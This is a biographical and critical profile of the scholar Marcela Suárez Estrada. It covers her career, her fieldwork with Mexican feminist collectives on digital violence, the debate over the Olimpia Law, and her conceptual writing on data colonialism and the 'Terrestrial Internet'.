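# Marcela Suárez Estrada: career, research on gender and technology, and views on AI in universities

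## Education, posts and current role

Marcela Suárez Estrada is a political scientist and feminist scholar of technology. She is Lecturer in Critical Intersectional Perspectives on AI at the School of Artificial Intelligence of Radboud University in Nijmegen, the Netherlands. She took her doctorate at Freie Universität Berlin and published from its Institute for Latin American Studies for most of a decade before joining Radboud. Her research in Berlin dealt with activist groups, especially feminist groups in Mexico, and with the technologies they use and those used against them. At Radboud she has joined colleagues in arguing against the uncritical adoption of AI in universities. She signs some of her papers Marcela Suárez or M. Suarez.

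### Doctorate and early work in Berlin

Her doctorate is in political science. Its exact date is unclear, but she must have finished it by early 2018, when she held a post for researchers who already had a doctorate. Freie Universität Berlin's *Dr. Marcela Suárez Estrada*, an undated staff page, lists only her rank, postdoc, and the title of her project, on new digital technologies and political participation in Latin America. It doesn't give the year of her degree, her thesis title or her supervisor. Her self-description at Radboud names academic fields but no degrees, so it doesn't cover her studies before the doctorate either.

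She belonged to the institute by 2014 and was then studying knowledge rather than the internet. On 30 March 2014, she and Sabina García Peter, also of the institute, interviewed the Argentine anthropologist Hebe Vessuri in Morelia, Mexico. They published excerpts as *Traducción de asimetrías en el conocimiento* in CROLAR, a journal of reviews on Latin American research. The issue was on "asymmetries of knowledge", meaning that some people have far better conditions for producing knowledge than others, and that institutions give some people's knowledge far more credit. In their introduction, the interviewers highlight themes of Vessuri's work that they think still matter, including the peripheral position of Latin American science, the ranking of scientific knowledge above other kinds, and the efforts of scientists from countries without a scientific tradition to win recognition.

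Vessuri answered largely from her own life. She had studied at Oxford, stayed away from Argentina after a military coup, and done her doctoral fieldwork there during the long breaks of the Canadian academic year. After returning to Argentina, she studied farming in the north and compared what people had learned by word of mouth with the techniques of the dominant commercial agriculture. She found that who held which kind of knowledge affected who held power. The government then jailed her husband, an anthropologist working with a labourers' cooperative, without charge, and the couple went into exile in Venezuela. There she began to study who certifies expertise, how opposing parties bring different versions of it to a dispute, and what happens to people whose knowledge nobody certifies.

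Vessuri told her interviewers that the same ranking exists within science. Journals, she said, at first have less confidence in a paper with a Latin surname on it, or from an institution in Latin America or Africa, than in one from the United States or Germany. She also thought that some of what people present as ancestral knowledge is sound and some is not, and that researchers have to test it case by case. These are Vessuri's opinions, but the interview shows what Suárez Estrada was asking at the time, including what the social study of science could add to an understanding of such inequalities.

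That field, science and technology studies, examines how people make, use and contest science and technology. Its researchers treat a laboratory or a journal as a social institution with a history, and ask who takes part, who pays, and who decides what counts as a result. Vessuri thought this work had taken the mystique out of science, but she still placed much of her hope for humanity in science, organised differently. Introducing a journal issue nine years later, Suárez Estrada, García Peter and Campos Motta (2023) instead emphasised the field's challenge to the idea that technical knowledge is neutral and objective. People have long disputed how far that challenge goes. One can hold that interests shape all research and still think some findings are better supported than others, or one can give up the idea that some are better supported.

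In *Colectivos sociales y ciborgs* (2016), one of her first articles on technology, Suárez Estrada discussed eight cases in which activists and artists had flown drones. On 27 January 2015, a group of organisations flew two packets of abortion pills by drone across the river from Frankfurt an der Oder, Germany, to Słubice, Poland. Two women took the pills on the spot while German police seized the controllers. In Rio de Janeiro, activists used 20 of some 1,200 aerial photographs to map Vila Autódromo, a neighbourhood threatened by construction for the 2016 Olympics, and the map served as evidence in the residents' legal defence. In Mexico City, a collective called Rexiste filmed street protests with a drone it named Droncita.

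In the article, she gives a feminist reading of drones that concerns how activists and their aircraft act together, rather than how many women fly them. She based it on the theorist Donna Haraway's figure of the cyborg, a hybrid of human and machine. She also argued that maps are not neutral, because they reflect the interests of whoever draws them. This must also be true of the map of Vila Autódromo, but its makers wanted it to count as evidence, so it had to be accurate as well as partisan. She relies on accuracy herself when she discusses a march in Mexico City on 2 October 2015. The press showed anarchists with explosives, and she contrasted those pictures with drone footage of a peaceful crowd, which she took to show what had really happened.

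Her eight cases show what activists can do with a drone, but they are weak evidence of how often it works, because she chose them as examples of groups contesting power and did not compare them with failed attempts.

This article and the postdoctoral project on the undated staff page are both about new technology and political participation. She therefore probably held the postdoctoral post around 2016, though the shared subject is the only evidence for that date. She was already narrowing her focus to violence against women in Mexico. She wrote about it in *Mediaciones tecnofeministas en contra de la violencia a las mujeres en México* (2016), a review essay that starts from the sociologist Manuel Castells's book on networked protest, and again in *Feminist politics, drones and the fight against the “Femicide State” in Mexico*.

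### The DiGiTal project, 2018 to 2020

In 2018 Suárez Estrada won her next post, one of thirteen places in DiGiTal, a joint programme of thirteen Berlin universities and colleges on digitalisation. The funding came from the Berlin Equal Opportunities Program (Berliner Chancengleichheitsprogramm), which the city's government has used since 2001 to support women in research and teaching, chiefly by bringing more of them into professorships and senior posts. Women held 32.5 per cent of Berlin's professorships in 2015. DiGiTal's share of the program for 2016 to 2020 was 2.4 million euros, according to Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Wissenschaftlerinnen und Künstlerinnen an Berliner Hochschulen gestalten gemeinsam den Prozess der Digitalisierung* (2018), a notice on the programme's launch. That is about 185,000 euros a place, before the costs of a coordinating office.

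Suárez Estrada's place, at Freie Universität, was one of four for postdoctoral researchers at the universities. Another six were for doctoral students at universities of applied sciences, and three were for projects at art schools. A committee of professors from the member institutions chose the winners in what the organisers called a highly competitive process. The other winners' projects ranged from algorithms in brain imaging to cycling clothes with built-in electronics. The funding was for three years, according to the Berlin University Alliance (2019), a consortium of the city's large universities.

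This fits the project dates of 1 January 2018 to 31 December 2020 given on Freie Universität Berlin's page *Feminist Politics and the fight against violence in the era of digitalization*. The plan was to study how feminist collectives use the internet and other digital technology against the violence women face online, and what new forms of political action result. It had two parts: fieldwork with collectives in Berlin and Mexico City, and a mapping of the collectives' interventions in public debate on Twitter and Facebook.

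Her main article from the project, *Feminist Strategies Against Digital Violence* (2023), is narrower than the plan. She worked with two collectives, both in Mexico City, and drew on interviews, observation and the groups' own materials. In the acknowledgements she writes that she could not have done the research without the Equal Opportunities Program and DiGiTal. She thanks no other funder, so the article doesn't show who paid for her work after December 2020. She stayed at the institute, where she was a research fellow in political science in 2022, and the 2023 article still lists her Berlin address.

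### The move to Radboud

She therefore left Berlin between 2023 and the middle of 2025. On 27 June 2025 she signed an open letter about AI in universities as a lecturer at Radboud University. The 2023 limit is less certain, because an author's address in a journal can be out of date by the time the issue appears. Her university profile, *Dr M. Suarez Estrada (Marcela)*, has no starting date. At the end of April 2026, it listed her as working five days a week, with teaching affiliations to the School of Artificial Intelligence and the Donders Institute, the university's centre for research on the brain and cognition.

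The Dutch version of her Radboud University page, *dr. M. Suarez Estrada (Marcela)*, lists her rank as *docent*. In the Netherlands this is mainly a teaching appointment, while an assistant professor is called a *universitair docent*. She also sits on the representative council of the Faculty of Social Sciences. Its Dutch name, *onderdeelcommissie*, is the legal term for a committee that represents the staff of one part of an organisation.

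On her profile, she describes her expertise as the ways AI systems reinforce social inequalities and the environmental harms of AI. Her two courses, Bias in AI and Sustainable AI, closely match these areas. She writes that she "will (co)teach" both, which suggests she wrote this in her first weeks in the job. It shows what the school hired her to teach, but not how often she has taught the courses since or how much of each is hers.

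### The fields she names

Suárez Estrada describes her background as decolonial theory, gender studies, and science and technology studies. Gender studies scholars examine how societies distinguish women from men and how that distinction affects people. The drone article is an example of the kind of question she takes from the field.

Decolonial theory holds that colonial hierarchies of power and knowledge outlived colonial rule. It comes out of Latin America and starts from the experience of the peoples whom Spain and Portugal colonised. *Latin American Decolonial Social Studies of Scientific Knowledge* (2016) discusses theorists who argue that colonialism in the Americas and modernity in Europe, including its capitalism and sciences, produced each other. They reject the familiar account in which Europe became modern by its own efforts and then exported the result. If they are right, the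 journal editor who trusts a German address over a Venezuelan one is following a hierarchy that dates from colonial rule. The theory does not settle which of two papers is correct, so Vessuri's advice to test claims case by case still applies.

The word "intersectional" in her job title refers to the way gender, race, class and other inequalities combine. Suppose a computer program screens 100 people from each of four groups and makes 15 mistakes about Black women, 5 about Black men, 5 about white women and 15 about white men. The error rate is 20 in 200 for women, for men, for Black people and for white people. An auditor who checks gender and race separately would find no disparity, even though the program is wrong about Black women three times as often as about white women.

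Vethman, Smit and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame* that the idea has its roots in Black feminist movements, and they complain that AI researchers often reduce it to a narrow technical lens. The invented program shows what this could look like. An auditor with a more detailed table of error rates would catch the fault, and an engineer could probably correct it, without either having to ask who decided to screen these people by computer or what happens to those the program turns down.

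## Fieldwork and documents on online violence against women in Mexico

Suárez Estrada, García Peter and Campos Motta describe in *Women in Movement & Feminisms* (2023) how women in Mexico City protested on 12 and 16 August 2019 against sexual violence by police officers, whom the protesters accused of raping two minors. The protests spread to 18 cities. Women staged performances outside a police station, painted graffiti on historic monuments and shared a hashtag meaning "they don't look after me, they rape me". Some of the feminist groups involved then received coordinated threats of rape and murder, while hashtags such as "not like that, ladies" began trending.

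Suárez Estrada discusses the threats and the hostile hashtags together, as ways of disciplining women who protest. She uses the term digital violence for threats, harassment, exposure of private images, surveillance and similar attacks carried out through digital technology. But a rape threat is an attack on a particular person, whereas someone who posts "not like that, ladies" may only dislike graffiti on a monument, even if thousands of such posts at once can drive a woman offline. This distinction matters more in a criminal code than in a description of a protest, and Mexican legislators were writing penalties in those same months.

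She had followed such protests for some years. In her 2016 review essay on Castells, signed Suárez, she described a march on 24 April 2016 that began in Ecatepec, then the municipality with the most presumed killings of women in Mexico. Feminist groups painted "Estado Feminicida" (femicide state) across a square in huge white letters, and the drone Droncita photographed it. She objected that Castells neglected power relations inside movements, including who has access to the technology and therefore who is represented. Her drone papers mainly cover activists' use of technology against the authorities, while her later fieldwork deals as much with people who use it against activists.

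### Two collectives in Mexico City

For the 2023 article, Suárez Estrada looked for groups in Mexico City that organised themselves as feminist collectives and had political projects against digital violence. She chose two whose members know each other and run workshops together.

Luchadoras began in 2012 with a blog about women whose projects the press ignored, and later had a weekly programme on an internet channel, according to CLADEM, a regional women's rights network. Luchadoras also does research and lobbies for what it calls a feminist internet. The Laboratorio de Interconectividades, founded in 2014, calls itself a nomadic space for experimentation that combines art, feminism and hacking.

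She used digital ethnography, fieldwork that follows a group both online and in person. From January 2018 to December 2020 she collected the groups' videos, posts and web pages, and took notes at workshops on subjects such as digital security and self-defence. She followed the protest of 16 August 2019 online and attended the Women's Day march of 8 March 2020. In face-to-face interviews of about two hours each, she asked members how they became activists, what they understood by politics and violence, and what their group wanted.

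The article analyses only one of four interviews with members of Luchadoras. It also uses an interview with the founder of the Laboratorio, with whom Suárez Estrada stayed in touch by text and voice message. The Luchadoras interview took place on 9 March 2018 and the founder's on 27 March 2019. Both were before the August protests, so her account of what followed must rest mostly on observation and documents.

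This material is good evidence of how organisers understand their work, since readers can compare what they said in interviews with what they did and published. Because Suárez Estrada selected only groups that fight back, it is poor evidence of how women generally respond to attacks. For *Chilling or resisting*, Guntrum, Forero Nuñez and Reuter (2025) interviewed 22 feminists in Colombia and Costa Rica who had experienced online violence, and found that most had both held back online and resisted. A study of two campaigning collectives will tend to miss the ways women hold back.

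The groups may be less unusual among organised activists. In *Digital bodies territories in dispute* (2024), a study by IM-Defensoras, a network of women human rights defenders, most participants already had access to resources on digital care and took a critical view of technology. However, these women were also in contact with an activist network, so the study cannot be taken to represent Mexican women in general.

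### From body maps to thirteen categories

Luchadoras wanted to answer officials who held that digital violence does no bodily harm, but official figures were of little help. In *La violencia en línea contra las mujeres en México*, a report that Luchadoras coordinated, Barrera and Rodríguez (2017) could find only one national survey, a 2015 survey of 90,024 homes that covered ten forms of "cyber-harassment". Almost a quarter of the people surveyed had experienced at least one, and 52.1 per cent of those were men. The most common form among women was spam or a computer virus. Counting junk mail together with threats makes the problem look minor and largely unrelated to gender.

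In March 2017, the collective brought together 25 activists and survivors from several Mexican states for a three-day workshop. The participants described the attacks they had experienced, then marked the effects on a map of the body. A member of Luchadoras told Suárez Estrada that it was the first time the women had named the attacks and connected them with effects on their bodies. The collective documented effects including sweating, nausea, crying and pains in the head, back, stomach and kidneys, as well as fear, rage and depression. Suárez Estrada began her fieldwork ten months later, so she relied on the member's recollection and the group's publications for her account of the workshop.

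The next step was a typology of the attacks, which Luchadoras published that November. It has 13 categories, and a single case can fall into several of them. For example, a man might put spyware on his former partner's phone, copy an intimate picture, threaten to publish it unless she comes back to him, and then publish it. This involves unauthorised access, extortion, and the release of private information without consent. If the police then tell her that nothing has happened to her, their response falls into a fourth category, failure to act by those with the power to do so. The other nine are manipulation of information, impersonation, stalking, discriminatory remarks, harassment, threats, smears, sexual exploitation by means of technology, and attacks that shut down a person's channels of expression.

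Suárez Estrada writes that the typology came from the women's testimony, which Luchadoras compared with international categories and discussed with other Mexican organisations. According to Barrera and Rodríguez, Luchadoras, SocialTIC (a technology organisation) and the Association for Progressive Communications based it on two years of documenting cases and supporting women under attack, and adjusted it after testing it on those cases. The accounts are compatible, since the workshop took place during those two years, but the thirteen categories did not come from the workshop alone.

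The body maps work fairly well as an answer to the officials. A few credible cases of women who vomited or could not sleep after a threat are enough to refute the claim that digital violence never harms bodies. But the maps are testimony from people whom Luchadoras invited because of what had happened to them, and they cannot show how common such effects are or how long they last. A court would also have to decide whether nausea legally counts as bodily harm.

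Including official inaction among the thirteen categories puts the authorities who dismiss complaints on the list of those responsible, which is plainly part of the purpose. But anyone who used the list to count attacks would get a higher total wherever the police were unhelpful, even if the number of aggressors stayed the same.

Suárez Estrada reports figures that the collective Luchadoras gathered in a second investigation, about women running for office. Luchadoras searched the press and social networks, conducted interviews and sent information requests to the government. It documented 85 attacks involving digital technology on 62 women candidates in 24 states, and sorted them into nine types. In 62 per cent of the attacks, or about 53, it found patterns related to gender, such as insults about a candidate's looks or the sale of a collection of sexualised pictures of "the best female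 candidates". It concluded that the attacks were coordinated.

The collective's count shows that attacks on candidates were widespread, and the true number was probably higher because the collective could only count the attacks it found. Suárez Estrada also writes that the violence left women candidates unable to run, but the count can't establish that without evidence about why particular women withdrew. She gives no matching count for men, so the figures don't show how much more often women were targeted.

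### Hackfeminist self-defence

The Laboratorio takes a more physical approach. Since 2015 it has worked with the group Comando Colibrí on workshops that combine martial arts, feminist self-defence and ways for women to look after one another online. It calls this hackfeminist self-defence. The Laboratorio uses "hackfeminism" to mean a political practice that challenges exclusion and violence in technology, including the idea that a hacker is a male expert. It considers the body the first technology, and believes a woman who wants to take technology apart and see how it works can start there without much technical knowledge.

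Participants therefore rarely used computers. In one exercise they imitated antennas with their bodies, to become aware that information on the internet travels through physical equipment, which affects people and places. In others they practised how to move when they see violence coming, so that they respond with a plan instead of only reacting. The founder told Suárez Estrada that the exercises brought back memories of violence from years before, and that self-defence in Mexico is a communal process in which women support one another. She also connected defending a body with defending the land where it lives, an idea Latin American feminists call body-territory.

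The groups' events included digital security training as well as physical exercises. Imitating an antenna does not prevent password theft, but such exercises might give participants confidence and people to call. Suárez Estrada has testimony that women felt stronger afterwards, but she did not measure whether they suffered fewer attacks, and her study's design would not have allowed it.

Her boldest claim is that these practices are themselves a kind of justice that the state cannot provide. Political theorists often discuss justice in terms of how a society distributes goods and whom it recognises as equals, both of which people demand from institutions. Suárez Estrada argues that the collectives "perform" justice without waiting for an institution, meaning that they bring it about by acting it out. They do this by establishing among themselves that a wrong happened, that it hurt, and that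 the victim can act again. Her argument draws on new feminist materialism, a group of theories in which bodies and devices, as well as words, shape what is politically possible.

Whether to accept Suárez Estrada's position depends on what justice requires. In the example of the stolen picture, the aggressor takes no part in the workshop, which neither punishes him nor makes him compensate his victim. If justice requires either, she has received support but not justice. The position is stronger if justice includes public acknowledgement and a restored ability to act, since a group can provide some of both.

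Barrera and Rodríguez cite figures showing that 88.4 per cent of Mexican women who experience violence take no action with the authorities, and that only 1.6 per cent of femicide cases end in a sentence. After the August 2019 protests, attempts at dialogue with the Mexico City government failed, and women formed assemblies that discussed setting up self-defence groups across the city. Luchadoras did not abandon institutions, however. It wrote its 2017 report for the United Nations rapporteur on violence against women and sought to influence public officials.

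### The Olimpia Law

Other Mexican feminists wanted the state to punish digital violence. Their best-known campaigner, Olimpia Coral Melo Cruz, was 18 when a sexual video of her and her partner spread without her consent. In Universidad de los Andes' *No necesitas tocar un cuerpo para violarlo a través del espacio digital*, she describes the video's spread as a violation of her body without physical touch. The two collectives agree with her on this point but disagree with her about the remedy.

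Supporters of a criminal law argue that it fills a gap. Melo Cruz (2024) writes in *Violencia Digital* that until recently the law did not recognise digital violence as a crime, so nobody could be punished for it. *Violencia sexual digital contra las mujeres en México* (Hernández Oropa, Chavarría García and colleagues, 2024), a study led by members of her organisation, reports that prosecutors turned away most such complaints, including hers, and told women to be more careful next time. A few prosecutors tried to treat the cases as slander or offences against morals, usually without success. Supporters also expect a criminal law to change attitudes, because it would show people that whoever shares the video is at fault.

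In 2014 they proposed a general law that would have set out the responsibilities of technology companies as well as criminal penalties. Local legislators received it with indifference or contempt, and the campaign turned to amending existing laws, namely the criminal codes and the laws on women's right to a life free of violence.

The "Olimpia Law" is therefore a set of state and federal reforms adopted between 2018 and 2022. Yucatán published the first in June 2018, though not in the campaign's wording, and Puebla followed in December. Fourteen states published theirs in 2019, more than in any other year. Mexico City's congress voted for its version in December 2019 and published it in January 2020. Late in 2020 the federal Senate passed a national version with 87 votes and, according to Vocero (2020), returned it to the Chamber of Deputies because senators had added a provision on violence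 in the media. The deputies approved it in April 2021, and it took effect on 2 June. San Luis Potosí was the last of the 32 states to adopt a reform, in March 2022.

The federal crime is recording or sharing intimate sexual images, video or audio of an adult without that person's consent. The penalty is three to six years in prison and a fine, which can be increased by up to half if, for example, the offender is a current or former partner. The law mainly covers one of Luchadoras' thirteen categories. It does not cover the threats of rape and murder that followed the 2019 protests, so a victim of those would have to rely on other offences.

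In *Feminist struggles against criminalization of digital violence*, Suárez Estrada (2022) asks why feminists argued over this law with the state and with other women's groups. She used textual analysis to study documents by feminist organisations that opposed criminalisation. She argues that criminal penalties can endanger the human rights of politically active women, such as human rights defenders, activists and journalists. She dates the law to 2019, which fits the Mexico City vote but not the federal reform.

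The kind of case she fears could arise under the federal law. If a man sent a journalist an unsolicited naked picture of himself and she published it under his name to expose him, she would have shared an intimate image of an adult without consent. The article that defines the crime makes no exception for publication in the public interest. A prosecutor might well decline to charge her, but the man could file a complaint and she would need a lawyer. Activists also had particular reasons to distrust the authorities. Civil society groups had reported more than 80 attempts between January 2015 and July 2016 to attack Mexican journalists and rights defenders with Pegasus, spyware sold only to governments.

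The free-expression group Article 19 made a related case in its *Carta técnica sobre la penalización de la difusión sin consentimiento de imágenes* (2020). It warned of disproportionate limits on expression and of harm to young people. It also cited an impunity rate of up to 99.3 per cent for crimes in general, and doubted that such a justice system could solve a problem of inequality by adding another offence. Even a rarely enforced law can hurt activists, because a prosecutor who ignores most complaints can still pursue the few that suit someone powerful, and it would not take many such cases to make other women cautious.

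Suárez Estrada proposes public policies that go beyond criminalisation, and argues that governing digital violence is more a struggle among groups with different aims than a search for the right rule. She also wants a broader concept of digital violence against women in politics that accounts for the many parties involved in governing the internet. Among opponents of criminalisation, Article 19 called for digital literacy teaching for children and young people and for campaigns against discrimination, with criminal law as a last resort. Such measures take time to work, if they work at all, and offer little help to a woman whose video is already spreading.

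She analysed documents from one side, so her article is evidence of the opponents' reasons, but it can't show how Mexican feminists divided overall or whether the dangers came about. She also wrote it when the law was new. Later evidence is patchy, and the fullest comes from the law's campaigners. Hernández Oropa and colleagues asked 33 justice institutions how many investigations they had opened. Fourteen gave figures, which total 8,859 investigations between January 2019 and July 2023. Almost three-fifths were in Mexico City and Querétaro, while Yucatán had none.

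Investigations rose every year from 2019 to 2022, and the campaigners credit the law. The law is probably part of the reason, since the police cannot open a file on an act that is not an offence. But the increase could also come from more attacks, or from more women knowing that they can report them, and it doesn't show that violence fell.

The outcomes of the cases are harder to establish because none of the institutions supplied information about sentences. There have been individual successes, such as the closure in 2023 of an online market in Hidalgo with about 12,000 images of 697 women and girls. The columnist Belem Bolaños cites an earlier report of 2,143 investigations in 18 states up to 2020. Of these, 83 per cent were still open, and the rest had ended in an alternative settlement or early termination. So far the opponents' doubts about the justice system look better founded than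 the supporters' hopes of punishment.

These figures can't be used to assess Suárez Estrada's own warning because they don't separate out complaints against activists or journalists. The general concern remains, however. Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights organisation, reports in its *Contribution to the Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights’ call* (2026), on the protection of human rights defenders, that it has documented the impact of cybercrime rules around the world. That is a reason to look for such cases in Mexico, but it isn't evidence that the Olimpia Law has produced them.

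The law has changed what public bodies do, though mostly in the easier ways. They reported 725 activities against digital sexual violence to Hernández Oropa and colleagues, of which 517 were talks and similar events for the public, 56 were training for their own staff, and 16 were new protocols. Prosecutors in Mexico City complained that platforms refuse to identify suspects on the grounds that their servers are abroad, where the offence doesn't exist. According to Gaceta UNAM's *Ley Olimpia*, the movement behind the law has since joined lawyers and researchers in proposing changes to the North American trade agreement to deal with abuses on platforms. The movement had already hoped to cover these companies in 2014.

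## Conceptual work on the internet, land and colonial power

While studying the Mexican collectives, Suárez Estrada also wrote about what the internet takes from land and from the people who live on it. She published three co-authored texts on the subject in 2022. Two are mainly conceptual, and the third is a small interview study.

### From data colonialism to body-territory

This work starts from *Making data colonialism liveable* (2019), in which the media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argue that companies are appropriating human life itself by arranging daily activities to yield profitable data. Couldry and Mejias call these arrangements data relations. For example, a passenger who hails a taxi in the street and pays cash leaves little record of the trip, but one who orders the ride through an app must hand over data on where she was, where she went and when.

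Couldry and Mejias reject the slogan that data is the new oil. Oil is in the ground whether or not anyone drills for it, but data about a taxi ride exists only if somebody sets up a system to record it. They use the word "colonialism" literally, to mean the long-term function of colonial rule, which was to take resources, make the taking seem normal, and so fuel the growth of capitalism. They argue that the seizure of land and labour made industrial capitalism possible, and that the seizure of data is preparing a further stage of capitalism that is still undefined.

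In *Terrestrial politics and body-territory* (2022), Márcia Tait, Alcides dos Reis Peron and Suárez Estrada accept that data colonialism makes the exploitation of people through data seem normal, but argue that the analysis should extend to the exploitation of bodies and territories. Couldry and Mejias put "territory" in quotation marks when they write that companies set out to acquire it, whereas Tait and colleagues mean actual land. A taxi app, for example, runs on a phone made of mined metals and on data centres that need power and water, so an account that deals only with the passenger leaves out the people who live beside the mine.

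They first draw on Bruno Latour, the French sociologist of science. In his "terrestrial politics", Latour rejects the idea that the earth is a passive background to human affairs. He distinguishes the territory people live in from the territory they live off, which they seldom see or argue about, and wants politics to include both. An office worker in Berlin, for example, also lives off places where companies mine lithium or cool servers.

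Tait and colleagues then bring in body-territory, an idea from Indigenous and community feminism that also appeared in the Mexican self-defence workshops. Clare and Habermehl (2024), in *Terrestrial bodies*, connect it with a slogan of the Maya activist Lorena Cabnal, "Territorio Cuerpo-Tierra" (territory body-earth), which treats bodies and the earth as continuous. Tait and colleagues argue that it adds an account of power to Latour's proposal. Latour's distinction shows that the office worker depends on a mine, but not who falls ill there or who agreed to the digging. Body-territory starts with the woman living by the mine, who sees the poisoning of the river as an injury to herself.

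The idea of body-territory makes it harder to accept weighing a poisoned river against the mine's revenue, as an economist might, because few people think a benefit to one person cancels an injury to another. But almost any road or hospital harms somebody, so anyone who uses the idea to judge projects still needs a way to decide which harms rule a project out.

### The Terrestrial Internet

Suárez Estrada developed the argument with Sebastián Lehuedé, who studies the governance of digital technology. Their *Towards a Terrestrial Internet* (2022) introduces a group of articles in *Tapuya*, a journal of Latin American science and technology studies. The "Terrestrial Internet" is an imaginary, a shared way of picturing the internet that affects how people design and govern it. They contrast it with the picture in John Perry Barlow's 1996 declaration, which described cyberspace as a world "not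 where bodies live". They think the term "the cloud" perpetuates that picture, and that "artificial intelligence" similarly steers discussion towards abstract questions about how humans and robots think.

They claim that the new imaginary has four features. It comes from groups that others have dismissed as backward, including women, Indigenous people, Afro-descendants and workers. It emphasises the politics of the places where the internet's physical equipment meets the land. It allows for resistance and for new alliances, including some with non-humans. For example, Afro-descendant communities in Brazil use baobab fruit to carry the hardware of their own network, Baobáxia. Finally, it links the internet to the extraction and occupation that began with the Spanish and Portuguese invasions more than five centuries ago.

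The articles support this unevenly. The editors asked contributors questions about disputed territories and the destruction of Indigenous worlds, so the articles' shared focus on those themes is weak evidence that the imaginary is spreading. One article, on coordinated Twitter campaigns in Mexico during the pandemic, has little to do with land. The editors also write that the imaginary comes from affected groups and not from academics, but they named it and listed its features themselves.

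### The observatory in the Atacama

The group's most detailed case of a land dispute, in Chile's Atacama Desert, comes from Lehuedé's fieldwork, not Suárez Estrada's. Observatories there produce about 16.5 petabytes of data a year, and officials and companies hope to build an industry around this data. Lehuedé examined the case in his doctoral thesis and in *Territories of data* (2022). He interviewed 34 astronomers, engineers, policymakers and Indigenous activists between December 2018 and May 2019, according to the slides for his talk *The Future of Extractivism* (2024).

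The ALMA observatory has 66 radio antennas near the village of Toconao, on land that the Lickan Antay people regard as theirs. Lehuedé (2021) describes two disputes in *Governing Data in Modernity/Coloniality*. The first began in 2002, when the state science agency granted ALMA a concession on the Chajnantor mountain. Wilfredo Cruz, who negotiated for the Lickan Antay, recalled officials arguing that the project would benefit more than 5,000 people, while his community had 400 or 500. He answered that his people had looked after the ecosystem for over 12,000 years.

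The second dispute was about a gas pipeline, some 25 kilometres long, that ALMA proposed in 2016. ALMA's consultants made three field visits and found no significant problem. The community insisted on checking, and its elders found 22 colonies of the chululo, a burrowing rodent no more than 30 centimetres long. A committee of ministers in Santiago later let the project go ahead, provided that ALMA protected the animals.

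The burrows are the strongest evidence in the case because anyone could go and look at them. The activist Leticia González Silvestre explained that the elders had walked this ground before there were cars or paved roads, and that younger people like herself could not have spotted the burrows either. So experience walking the land mattered more than ancestry, and an environmental assessor could act on that by hiring the elders.

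Lehuedé argues that the two sides disagree about what land is, as well as how to use it. Chilean policy treats clear skies or cold weather as assets that can attract foreign investors. The Council of Atacameño Peoples, which represents the communities, describes sky, earth, water and heritage as an indivisible whole. In their decision, the ministers could protect the chululos as a separate item and approve the pipeline, but that would not resolve the objection of someone who thinks the territory is indivisible. ALMA has paid for local projects and archaeological sites, but the activists still complained that it did not talk with them as equals.

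Suárez Estrada and Lehuedé acknowledge a tension between their two main ideas. Latour emphasises that the climate crisis is unprecedented and calls for new ways of living. Indigenous movements that defend territory see the damage as centuries old and want to preserve ways of living that already exist. The editors prefer to keep both ideas without merging them, and note that the Atacama activists appeal to both ancestral tradition and sustainable development.

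That may work for a protest, but it is harder when someone has to approve or refuse a project. Lehuedé also describes Datagonia, a company's plan to build data centres in Patagonia, where the cold climate would reduce the power needed for cooling. Someone worried mainly about the climate might welcome the plan, while someone worried mainly about dispossession would first ask who lives there and whether they agreed. The introduction has no rule for cases where the two concerns conflict.

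### Digital sovereignty in four collectives

The third text is closer to Suárez Estrada's fieldwork. In *Construyendo soberanía digital en América Latina* (2022), Jenny Guerra-González, Suárez Estrada and Teresa Cerratto-Pargman asked what four collectives, one in Argentina and three in Mexico, meant by digital sovereignty and how they practised it. The researchers took the term to cover independence, control and autonomy over digital infrastructure, technology and data. They chose collectives that had grown and had lasted more than five years on average.

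They interviewed co-founders for an hour to an hour and a half. Three of the interviews took place online in early 2021. They transcribed the recordings in full, used software to help identify themes, and discussed the themes until all three authors agreed. The fourth, with the Laboratorio de Interconectividades, took place in person in March 2019. Suárez Estrada almost certainly also used this interview in her article on digital violence, so it's unclear how much of it was about sovereignty.

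Atalaya Sur works in Villa 20, a poor settlement of more than 30,000 people in Buenos Aires. It provides internet connections and trains residents to install and run them, and some former electricians now do this work. Its founders want people to produce content as well as consume it. They also believe digital sovereignty requires a strong state to regulate companies, since companies don't extend their networks to places that don't interest them.

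Sursiendo, a group in Chiapas, uses the term sovereignty in almost the opposite sense, to mean a community's autonomy in choosing and using technology, through free software, decentralised platforms and protection from surveillance. Its interviewee thought politicians' talk of national technology was rather empty because the internet crosses borders. The group also works on land in the literal sense, and one of its members, Jes Ciacci, later wrote about resistance to mining in Chiapas for *Resisting Data Colonialism* (2023).

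For the Laboratorio, sovereignty starts with the body and with autonomous networks beyond the internet. Its co-founder said that free software is nothing without the feminist movement, because it would otherwise reproduce freedoms that leave women out. Laboratorio El Rule, also in Mexico, organises public conversations where people without technical training discuss what technology should do. It distrusts digital literacy campaigns that tell people how to use a computer and objects to the idea that everyone must be connected. Its interviewee said that nobody can demand a fair algorithm before people have discussed what would be fair, or while machine-learning databases leave out Mexican and Central American faces.

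The range of answers is the study's best result, and it undercuts one of the study's own generalisations. Guerra-González and colleagues associate state control with thinking about digital sovereignty in the global North, and resistance to the corporate internet with the South, but Atalaya Sur, a southern collective, wants the state to take charge. Suárez Estrada and Lehuedé nevertheless cite the study when they write that the alternative ideas of digital sovereignty emerging in Latin America are not linked to the nation-state, a claim that fits Sursiendo well but Atalaya Sur poorly.

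The authors also conclude that such efforts are becoming a counterweight to digital colonialism. Interviews with founders can show that the groups intend this, but the authors would need other evidence to show that it is happening. For example, they would need to know how many households in Villa 20 had left the commercial providers, in a country where two companies held about 80 per cent of the internet market. Since the authors chose only groups that had survived, the study can't show how often such projects fail.

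### Does "colonialism" explain these cases?

All three texts are useful for finding what a concept leaves out, and one clear example is enough to show such a gap. A theory of the internet that mentions only users looks incomplete once someone points out that a data centre needs water. The texts do not measure how much water, energy or illness is involved. Lehuedé cites an estimate of 205 terawatt-hours a year for the world's data centres, but a global total does not show the effects on a particular village. To show that digital technology harms women near a mine, researchers would need to find out how much of the mine's output goes into digital equipment, what has entered the water, and whether the women's health is worse than that of similar women elsewhere.

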